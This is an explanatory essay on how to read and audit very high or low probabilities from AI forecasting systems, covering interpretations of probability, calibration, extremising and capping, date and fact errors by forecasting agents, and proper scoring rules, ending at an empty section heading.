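# How to read and audit very high confidence in AI forecasts of one-off events

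## What a probability for a one-off event says

A probability forecast puts a number between 0% and 100% on an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. Meteorologists, pollsters and intelligence analysts have long issued such forecasts. AI forecasters, which are usually language models with search and added software, now issue them for events such as elections, wars, treaties and court rulings. Extreme confidence means a probability above 95% or below 5%. It is hardest to judge for a one-off event, which people will observe once and cannot rerun under the same conditions.

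A single outcome can't prove a probability right, and it can prove one wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives a 99% chance that a parliament will ratify a treaty this year, and a rival gives 70%. If parliament ratifies it, both were on the right side. If parliament votes it down, the first forecaster can reply that 99% left room for this. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) contrasts rain with temperature. Anyone can measure the temperature and compare it with the forecast, but no instrument measures the true probability of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't. Barack Obama described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a 55/45 situation. American troops found bin Laden there, but Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, still asks whether that outcome justified the 55% in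 any sense.

Extreme probabilities reach the public from several sources. Election models use polls and past results to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a $1 contract trading at 99 cents works as a 99% forecast. Forecasts about AI can also be at or near the extremes. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), lists that figure among the field's failures.

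Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build AI forecasters, typically by wrapping an ordinary language model in a program that leads it through a long research process. Alexander reports that AI forecasters reached the level of the best human forecasters in 2026. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites scores from ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute. The best specialised systems scored 68.8 points and the typical "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record, scored 68.9, though the two groups answered different questions. In a trial in the blog essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance, and Preseen's a 2.2% chance, of a US–China treaty to slow down AI with cryptographic checks on data centres.

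### Three readings of 99%

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a probability is, and the disagreement matters most for events that happen once.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of similar cases, called the reference class, in which the outcome occurred. A 99% chance of re-election would mean that 99 of every 100 comparable incumbents won. This reading is attractive because anyone can count a proportion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. More generally, a class of *n* cases yields frequencies only in steps of 1/*n*. The United States had held 60 presidential elections by 2024, and even the class of all of them cannot produce a frequency of 99%, since the nearest available values are 59 out of 60, or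 98.3%, and 100%.

Richard von Mises, who developed a frequency theory of probability in the early twentieth century, defined probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials. He accepted that single cases therefore have no probability, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one person. A 99% probability for next year's election would be meaningless for the same reason. Critics answer that his definition would also make "probability of death" meaningless for a million people, because every real group is finite.

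*Objective Probability* (2013) offers a milder frequentist reply, rejecting the division between repeatable and unique events, at least for practical decisions. The next toss of a coin is also, strictly, a unique event. People give heads a probability of one half because they place the toss in a class of tosses and have reason to believe that half of them land heads. A forecaster can place an election in a class in the same way. The 99% can then be read as a frequency, but the argument becomes one about which class to choose.

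The second reading treats probability as a degree of belief, which betting odds reveal. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, gave the classic definition, in which a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. On this reading, 99% means a willingness to pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, risking 99 cents to gain one. The definition doesn't require repetition, so it avoids the objection that single-case probabilities are meaningless. In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, Appleby (2004) urges physicists to adopt a view of this kind, in which probability statements apply directly to individual events. One argument for it is that a thousand coin tosses are also one run of a thousand-toss experiment, so a claim about how that run will come out is a claim about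 a single event.

Betting can expose inconsistent degrees of belief. Someone who would pay 99 cents for a "yes" ticket and 3 cents for a "no" ticket on the same question would spend $1.02 on a pair that pays $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a sure loss a Dutch book, and a person avoids it by obeying the laws of probability. But a person can obey those laws and still give 99.9% to an absurdity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Frank Ramsey, who developed the belief reading in the 1920s, therefore judged whether a degree of belief was reasonable by the habit that produced it. If someone habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, their best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion that are. For an AI forecaster, the counterpart of the habit is the system that turns questions into probabilities.

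Betting prices also measure probabilities poorly near 0% or 100%. If a prize divides into only 100 parts, prices cannot distinguish an impossible event from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a chance of about 0.4%. Prices are also unreliable when the event would make the winnings worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The odds that people would accept on a nuclear war have the same defect. Describing probabilities in terms of bets does not require an AI forecaster to have beliefs in a human sense, since its owner can place the bets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one company founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

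The third reading treats probability as a physical tendency, or propensity, in the world. Karl Popper proposed it in 1957 to make sense of statements such as "this radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years". He first attributed the tendency to a repeatable set-up, where it produced long-run frequencies. He later attributed it to the whole physical situation on a particular occasion, so that it changes as the situation changes. On that version, 99% for an election measures how strongly the state of the country on the day of the forecast tends to produce one result. *Single-case probabilities* (1991) argues that propensity is the only objective account that makes proper sense of single cases as well as long runs. *Single Case Probabilities and the Social World* (1999) applies Popper's idea to social science, where the frequency reading does not explain how an individual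 case relates to the aggregate.

Critics accept that the propensity reading gives meaning to a probability for a single event, but they object that nobody can test it. The philosopher Donald Gillies calls single-case propensities "metaphysical rather than scientific", and Spiegelhalter finds the idea "practically unverifiable". Some defenders compare propensity to electric charge, which nobody sees directly either. The comparison is weak, because physicists learned how charge behaves by experiment, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show how propensities behave.

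The belief and propensity readings can also differ on the same question. If a court's judges have voted but not yet published the ruling, the result is fixed and no tendency remains, but a forecaster's 99% can still express how sure someone outside the court should be. Spiegelhalter illustrates this by flipping a coin, looking at it and covering it. His audience still offers 50–50, although the only remaining uncertainty is their own ignorance. The belief reading works in both situations, which makes it the most useful of the three for forecasts of human affairs, but it has no built-in standard for telling a good 99% from a bad one.

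### Odds and the evidence behind them

The strength of an extreme forecast is easier to see in odds than in percentages. The odds in favour of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Probability | Odds in favour | Expected misses | Increase in odds over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 11 times |
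| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 times |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 times |

The last column is also a measure of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the event will happen ÷ probability of the evidence if it will not).

The ratio in brackets is the strength of the evidence. A forecaster who starts from even odds needs evidence of strength 9 to reach 90%. Reaching 99% takes evidence 11 times as strong, and each later row takes evidence about 10 times as strong as the row before, even though the gains shrink from nine percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. Suppose three findings are each ten times as probable if a candidate is going to win as if she is not. Together they turn even odds into 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%, but only if they are independent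 of one another given the result. Three newspaper reports that all rest on one leaked memo count roughly as one finding.

Odds also change how disagreements look. The FutureSearch and Preseen systems gave 7% and 8.8% for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Their forecasts for the treaty, 1% and 2.2%, were only 1.2 points apart. But in odds, the systems disagreed more about the treaty (99 to 1 and 44 to 1 against) than about colds (about 13 to 1 and 10 to 1 against).

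The same arithmetic partly resolves the puzzle about single outcomes. Compare a forecaster who gave 99% with one who gave 50%. If the event happens, the 99% forecaster had given that result about twice the probability the other did, which is weak evidence in favor of the 99% forecaster. If it doesn't happen, the 50% forecaster had given that result 50 times the probability the other did. (At 95%, the level of one missed election forecast in Wisconsin, the factor is 10.) A single miss does not refute a 99% forecast, but it should reduce trust in the forecaster considerably, while a single hit should increase it very little.

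### Calibration and sharpness

Supporters of all three readings can accept one kind of test, which is to compare many forecasts with what happened. Under Spiegelhalter's favourite definition of probability, a 70% forecast means that the event should occur on 70% of all the occasions when the forecaster says 70%. Forecasts are grouped by the probability given, not by the similarity of the events as a frequentist would group them, so an election, a court ruling and a company merger can all belong to one class of 99% forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen.

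A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very useful. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 possible events happen, so the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 10%. Forecaster A gives every event 10%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Forecaster B gives 1% to 800 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 46% to the other 200, of which 92 happen. B is just as well calibrated and much more useful, because people can mostly stop worrying about the 800. B's forecasts are sharper, which means they lie further from the base rate, towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness is useless without calibration. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% is as sharp as possible, but wrong about half the time.

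A forecaster can be well calibrated over a whole record but poorly calibrated on parts of it. In Dawid's example, it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated over the year, as is one who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. But it rains on every odd-numbered day, so the 50% forecaster is poorly calibrated on those days. Similarly, an AI forecaster's 99% forecasts could come true 99% of the time overall, yet be overconfident about wars and too cautious about routine votes.

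Calibration does not require a true probability to compare the forecast with. Dawid wants to judge forecasts by outcomes alone, and denies that objective individual risks exist. In *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), a reply to Spiegelhalter, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to treating probability as a special case. He argues that straight lines and angles do not exist in the world either. They belong to mathematical models, which people can test against reality and improve where the predictions are wrong.

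A good calibration record does not show that a forecaster's probability for a new event is the only correct one. Dawid proves that if two forecasters use the same information and both stay calibrated on every subset that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This is the closest his approach comes to defining a "correct" probability, but it does not fix a value for any particular event, because a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts without affecting long-run calibration. The probability also depends on the information used. On days when a forecaster with little data gives 40%, a better-informed one may give anything from 5% to 95%, provided that those forecasts average 40%. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give 80% and 99% to the same event without either being at fault.

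Applying a record to a new case takes a further judgement. De Finetti called events exchangeable for a person if that person's probabilities do not depend on the order of the events. He proved that such a person should act as if all the events shared one unknown chance, which a long record then roughly reveals. Dawid illustrates the limits with students taking an exam. The overall failure rate is a reasonable probability that Karl will fail while nobody knows anything about him, but not once they learn that he is particularly bright. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* raised an objection of this sort to the 1% forecast for a US–China treaty. Its author, whose own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, had an "uh oh" moment on seeing the number, then decided that the question was outside the range of things AI forecasters are probably good at.

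## Find out what was predicted and how the number was made

Readers need to know exactly which event an extreme probability refers to before they can judge it. FutureSearch's 1% forecast, for example, was for a US–China treaty with cryptographic checks. A treaty that relied on human inspectors might not count, so a reader could accept the 1% and still think some other kind of treaty fairly likely.

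Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write a forecast of an event as

forecast = P(*Z* = 1 | *I*ₜ), with *t* earlier than *τ*.

Here *Z* is 1 if the question settles as "yes", *I*ₜ is the information available just before the forecaster issues the number at time *t*, and *τ* is the date on which the question settles. The question must also include a rule for what counts as "yes".

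The resolution rule can make an event much more likely than its headline suggests. *Can AI Reason About Politics* describes a political scientist's work building an AI agent to trade on Kalshi. One contract asked whether Donald Trump would add himself to Mount Rushmore, but it would pay out if he merely submitted an executive order. Deadlines matter just as much. If a government has a 1% chance of falling in any given month, the right forecast is 99% that it survives one month, but about 89% that it survives a full year.

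The time a forecast was issued shows how far the news had already settled the question. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows the price of a contract on its release before the end of the year jumping to between 95 and 99 cents. A 97% forecast made the day after the announcement would have been unremarkable, even though the same forecast would have been bold two days earlier.

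The figure may also measure something other than the probability of the event. A forecaster can be very confident that the chance of rain is 30%, and some systems record the confidence and the probability separately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which keeps a probability and a "confidence level" side by side in its notes. If a system answers "no" with 99% confidence, the probability of the event is 1%. In casual conversation, a chatbot's "99% sure" may be a figure of speech with no estimate behind it.

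Other percentages come from counting. The sports data company Opta simulated the 2026 World Cup 25,000 times at each stage, and by 9 July France was winning 27.3% of the simulations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn’t Started* (2026). A team that won none of the 25,000 would show 0% but could still win the real tournament. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) calculated percentages from a language model's word probabilities instead of having the model write them down. They told the model to answer "yes" or "no", then divided the probability it assigned to "yes" by the total it assigned to both words.

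### Search and the first probability

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots"), describes some of the simplest, which search the internet once, run one simple prompt five times and submit a combination of the answers. The AIA Forecaster, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, is more elaborate. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately, each choosing new searches based on earlier results. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them, and a formula adjusts the final probability.

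Search supplies news that the model's training data lacks. Alur and colleagues tested its effect in August 2025 on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25, so the system without search must often have leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. A model with out-of-date knowledge can therefore make confident forecasts as well as vague ones.

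An AI system can also get somebody else's forecast from search or from its prompt. Murphy gives his system the current market price for questions that come from prediction markets. If such a system and the market both give 99%, the two forecasts are not independent. Copying the price would sometimes even improve the system's forecasts. Alur and colleagues point out that on market questions from ForecastBench, the best earlier language-model forecaster had the price in its prompt and scored 0.109, which is worse than the 0.096 scored by the price alone. They blocked their own system from the main prediction-market sites except when testing the effect of prices.

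After the search, the model reasons in text and states a probability. Alur and colleagues found that models tended to hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%. They asked OpenAI's o3 whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, according to Wikipedia. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 calculated about a 0.13% chance that it would fall in any given week. It still cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, such as an early time trial or a change to the Wikipedia page. This lowered the odds that Cielo would keep the record from 49:1 to about 32:1.

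Alur and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers. Instructions can also affect the number. Yuan and colleagues told their model that its score would reward precision and penalise overconfidence, and one Metaculus entrant allowed a bot to give probabilities as low as 0.1% and as high as 99.9%. The written reasoning helps a reader find such influences, but Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation may not support the conclusion that follows it.

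### What averaging does to an extreme number

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so most serious systems run it several times and combine the answers. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, and the median scored 0.1138. The choice between average and median hardly affected the score, but the method of combining can matter a great deal for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

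Many systems average log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 1% becomes −4.6.

| Ten runs | Average probability | Median | Average log-odds, turned back into a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 99%, one at 50% | 94.1% | 99% | 98.4% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 99.9999% | 91.0% | 90% | 96.6% |

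In the first row, a single doubtful run pulls the plain average out of the extreme range but doesn't change the median. In the second, one extremely confident run has a large effect on the log-odds average. A run at exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and would make the average infinite too, so a program that averages log-odds has to cap its inputs below 100%.

A supervising model can override the average. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all ten forecasts and give its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than plain averaging, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that ran new searches to settle disagreements, and replaced the average only when it rated its confidence in the change as high, did better, at 0.1125. Murphy tried a version of this and found it less accurate than averaging. In a system with such a supervisor, a final 99% may depend mainly on one late search,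 even if most of the ten runs gave lower probabilities.

Close agreement among runs is weak evidence that they are right. Murphy's structured notes reduced the typical spread between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions from 0.094 to 0.030. Its forecasts also became more accurate, but the runs had no new sources of information and agreed more because the program organised their work differently. With GPT-5.4, the same notes neither narrowed the spread nor clearly improved the forecasts.

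### Extremising

Extremising means moving a probability away from 50% after the model has produced it. The usual formula, a form of what statisticians call Platt scaling, is

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*.

Values of *a* above 1 move forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and values between 0 and 1 move them towards 50%. The constant *b* shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no". The AIA Forecaster uses *a* = √3 (about 1.73) and *b* = 0, with the following results.

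| Before | After | Odds before | Odds after | Strength of evidence that would justify the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 1.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 | 5 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 32 to 1 | 412 to 1 | 13 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99 to 1 | 2,861 to 1 | 29 |

The last column gives the strength of evidence, in the sense of Bayes' theorem, that a forecaster would normally need to make each move. The formula makes the move with no new evidence, and the more extreme the starting number, the stronger the evidence a forecaster would need. A reader who knows *a* and *b* can also calculate the original forecast from the published one. With these settings, a published 99% started as 93.4%, and a published 99.9% as 98.2%.

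Extremising makes sense when several forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose three analysts start from even odds, and each has one finding that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it will not, so each forecasts 90%. If the findings are independent, someone who knew all three would reach odds of 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9) and forecast 99.9%. The average of the three forecasts is still 90%, as if there were only one finding. Setting *a* to 3 corrects this exactly. But if all three analysts had read the same report, 90% would be right and *a* should be 1. The three forecasts are identical in both cases, so choosing *a* correctly requires knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

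Setting *b* = 0 also makes the formula treat 50% as the probability that someone with no evidence would give. For rare events, this can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a certain kind of crisis leads to war 1% of the time, and a forecaster finds evidence that raises the risk to 3%. The AIA settings turn 3% into 0.24%, so the published forecast would be about a quarter of the base rate, even though the evidence raised the risk.

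Ten runs of one language model seldom resemble the three analysts with separate findings. The runs share training and instructions, usually use the same search engine and read much of the same news. They can still find different evidence, and in Murphy's example five runs on one question moved apart for that reason. But some of the variation between runs is chance, and some mistakes are common to all of them. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one entrant reports that a bot made the same "very silly assumption" in every one of its "quasi-independent" predictors. When runs share a mistake like this, extremising makes the combined forecast more confident in it.

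Alur and colleagues justify extremising differently, as a way to undo hedging. If a model gives 60% to events that have an 85% chance, moving its forecasts closer to 0% or 100% should help whether or not its runs used different evidence. This is reasonable, but it depends on whether and how much the particular model hedges, which people can learn only from its past forecasts.

The adjustment improved the Brier score of the AIA Forecaster's ten-run average on the 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Superforecasters had scored 0.1110, so the system moved from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, though the final gap was not statistically significant. Applying the formula to the superforecasters' answers as well did not put them ahead.

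However, this result is weak evidence about forecasts near 0% or 100%. The largest gains came from forecasts that started between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024, so the test could hardly detect whether the formula was right to turn 97% into 99.8%. The formula also makes a forecast worse whenever it starts on the wrong side of 50%. The choice of *a* noticeably changes the published number too. The AIA Forecaster would have scored best on these questions with *a* = 2.27, which turns 90% into 99.3%, whereas √3 gives 97.8%. Alur and colleagues kept √3, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid tailoring the system to the test.

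In 2026, Yuan and colleagues, including Alur, published a test in which the same formula made forecasts worse. They tested a forecaster that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a search engine on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The formula worsened the forecaster's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs without the formula improved the score to 0.1417.

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause. The AIA Forecaster used o3, while the later study used a newer model and warned it about overconfidence, so there may have been less hedging to correct. The later study also adjusted single runs instead of an average of ten. Single runs contain more random error, which the formula enlarges.

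Other results are mixed too. Murphy saw small gains from recalibrating the model Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metaculus (2026) reports that fitting the formula to two quarters of bot forecasts improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. One entrant finished 20th in the autumn 2025 tournament with a fairly simple bot, then added extremising and several other features without testing whether each one helped, and finished about 63rd the next spring. Success with one system is weak evidence that an adjustment will help another system, or even the same system after a change of model.

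### Capping

Capping keeps a system's forecasts within a set range. Murphy's forecaster limits each run to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if the run reaches its time limit before submitting an answer. A forecast of 98% from one run could therefore have started as anything from 98% to 100%, and no run could give a probability as low as FutureSearch's 1% for the treaty.

The order of the steps also matters, because a cap limits the final forecast only if it is applied last. If a system caps a forecast at 98% and then applies the √3 formula, the published number is 99.9%.

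Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* provides some evidence for capping. After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers answered it, including 29 prize winners. Of the winners, 38% capped their forecasts (47% of the top 15 and 29% of the bottom half), and capping correlated with higher scores (0.48). Metaculus suggests that the likely reason is the scoring, because a very confident forecast based on a single misreading, invented fact or stale news story can wipe out a season of gains, while a correct extreme forecast earns only a limited reward.

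The pattern did not appear again in the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers spring 2026. Across about 40 bots, the correlation with score was −0.03 for capping and −0.30 for extremising, but no result was statistically significant after allowing for the 33 features tested. Both surveys were small, and winners had to answer the spring one to collect their prizes, so it remains unclear whether capping helps. The argument about mistakes that lose many points doesn't depend on the correlation, but it applies only to systems that make such mistakes often enough for the cap to save more points than it loses on correct forecasts.

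### False certainty from reading errors

Some extreme forecasts come from being wrong about what has already happened. Metaculus reports that bots repeatedly mistake open questions for settled ones and submit near-certain answers. One spring 2026 entrant lost 90 points by not telling the bot to assume that the event hadn't happened yet. Another traced a bot's worst result, almost twice as bad as its next worst, to not having a similar instruction.

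Months before the 2026 midterm elections, the Kalshi trading agent in *Can AI Reason About Politics* gave the Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress, compared with 20% in the market, and recommended the bet as its best opportunity. The agent wrote in its explanation that the elections had already taken place and that the Republicans had won. If that had been true, the forecast should have been 100%. The 52.9% looked moderate, so the agent's owner found the mistake only by reading the explanation.

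The same agent also got the year wrong. It gave almost no chance to a contract on Tim Cook stepping down as Apple's chief executive before 2027, on the grounds that only a few days were left. But 2026 had not yet begun, so there was a whole year to go. The agent's owner fixed most of these errors by putting today's date in the prompt and reminding the model to use current information. The essay also mentions a trading bot with a similar problem, which lost $100,000 after it detected Trump saying "fake news" and bought the contract for the wrong week.

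A model can get the date right and still get the relevant history wrong. Anthropic's Sonnet model, working inside the agent, correctly identified that a contract concerned the music chart just after Christmas. But it wrongly claimed that the Ronettes' "Sleigh Ride" rarely reached the top ten even at Christmas, and so ruled out a top-ten place. The song regularly ranks that high at Christmas, and it did so again that week. Three other companies' models gave the correct chart history, and Sonnet changed its forecast drastically after reading their answers. Repeated runs of Sonnet alone might all have made the same false claim.

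Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, published a mistake of this kind to millions of users. On 5 July 2026, an AI news feature in its prediction-market app showed a report that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2 at the World Cup. The match had not started, and Coinbase's market page showed a weather delay. Coinbase's head of consumer products said the company had fixed the error and updated its systems.

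Norway then won 2–1. PYMNTS notes that the AI had named the right winner and scorer but invented the score and the timing. In a record of predicted winners alone, the alert would count as a success, although it reported a result that did not yet exist. The alert could also have misled other AI forecasters. If ten runs had retrieved it and treated it as fact, all ten would have put Norway's chance near 100%. Neither averaging nor extremising would have corrected those forecasts, but checking the kick-off time would have.

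## See what the scoring rule rewards

Developers use scores to train AI forecasters, choose adjustments such as extremising and decide which version to release. If the score rewards exaggeration, a system can learn to forecast 99% when the evidence supports only 90%.

### Proper and improper rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*. The Brier loss is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

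*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecast does not affect *q*(1 − *q*). The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both raise the expected loss.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*. The expected score is therefore highest at the honest forecast, *p* = *q*.

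A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the right answer isn't proper, though it looks fair. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which rises with *p* whenever *q* is above 50%. Someone who believes 60% expects 0.52 for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%.

AI training can have the same flaw. If a model draws its answer at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability it gave to the right answer. *SanSi* (2026) points out that this "trains the answer, not the probability", and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident. Both papers describe fixing this by subtracting the model's probability for its chosen answer from the reward. A right answer given 99%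 probability then gets a reward of 0.01, and a wrong one gets −0.99. On average, training then moves the model towards a lower Brier score.

A later training step can also stop a proper rule from working. In a common method called GRPO, the model forecasts the same question several times, and the program takes the difference between each forecast's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can change the probability that the training aims at. Suppose the true probability is 90% and the model's forecasts are all close to 90%. By their formula, the target under the Brier score becomes about 98.8%, and it moves closer to 100% as the forecasts follow it. This may explain why standard GRPO pushed 39% of a model's forecasts to 0% or 100% in one experiment reported in *Automated Oracle*,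 accelxr's survey of AI forecasting. Ye and colleagues found that the division made their model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### The two scores near 0% and 100%

The log loss in this table is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

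| Forecast | Brier loss if the event happens | Brier loss if it doesn't | Log loss if the event happens | Log loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

A forecaster who says 99.9% instead of 99% is claiming to miss a tenth as often. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a miss is only 2% larger at 99.9% than at 99%. Under the log score, it is 50% larger, and the penalty for a miss at 100% is infinite.

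The difference is just as large in the expected cost of exaggerating.

| True probability | Forecast | Extra Brier loss expected | Extra log loss expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Under the Brier score, overstating a 95% probability as 99% adds the same expected penalty as overstating a 50% probability as 54%. But people who rely on the 99% forecasts will see five times as many failures as they expected.

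A leading Brier score is therefore very weak evidence that events a system forecasts at 99% happen about 99% of the time. Training on this score has the same weakness, because the correction for exaggerated forecasts near 0% or 100% is tiny compared with the random effect of individual outcomes.

Training on the log score may improve calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on 7,076 questions about news events using different proper scoring rules, including three copies on the log score and three on the Brier score. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions. The gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies averaged 0.043 for the log-trained copies and 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones, although their Brier scores were almost the same. But the worst log-trained copy had a larger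 gap than the best Brier-trained one. The test also grouped all forecasts between 90% and 100% together, so it cannot show whether the 99% forecasts improved.

Programmers often limit the log score to avoid infinite losses. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of past questions for testing and training AI forecasters, counts any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating log loss. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. For example, someone who believes 99.8% expects a log loss of 0.0144 for saying so, but only 0.0138 for saying 100%, because the floor limits the penalty for a miss. Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts at both ends, so that 100% counted as 99.9%. This removes the reward for saying 100%, but 99.9% and 99.9999% then receive the same score.

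The log score can also favor wrong answers when a model chooses its own answer, such as the name of the next prime minister, and then states its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines training that adds a proper score to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The model can therefore score higher by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. With the Brier score, the plausible answer earns 0.25 on average and the absurd one still earns 0.

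### Small samples and rare events

On a short list of questions, one confident miss can decide a ranking by log score. A miss at 99.9% carries a penalty of 6.9. A forecaster would gain about the same amount by saying 75% instead of 70% on 100 events that all happened. accelxr adds that a cautious forecaster facing few questions may hedge towards 50% to avoid such a loss, even though the rule is proper.

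A short list can also hide exaggeration. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 99% chance, and one forecaster says 99% every time while another says 99.9%. There is about a 60% chance that all 50 events will happen, and if they do, the exaggerator will have the better score. If one event fails to happen, the exaggerator's total loss is 6.96 and the honest forecaster's is 5.10. A ranking that changes when each system's worst question is left out is not a reliable guide to skill. A confident miss is still worth investigating, since it may come from a reading error that will recur.

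Seismologists have to score forecasts far below 1%. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1%, similar to one estimate for the area around L'Aquila in Italy shortly before the 2009 disaster. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%, so a forecaster who says 0.3% does worse on average than one who rules the earthquake out. Under the log score, the forecast of 0% has an infinite expected loss. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be right where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

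They also calculated how often each score would identify the better of two forecasts across 10,000 places, if the true probability was 0.1% everywhere and the rival forecast was a third of that. The log score clearly favoured the true forecast 30% of the time, and the Brier score did so 21% of the time. In nearly all other cases, there was too little data to choose between the forecasts.

### Improper scores in use

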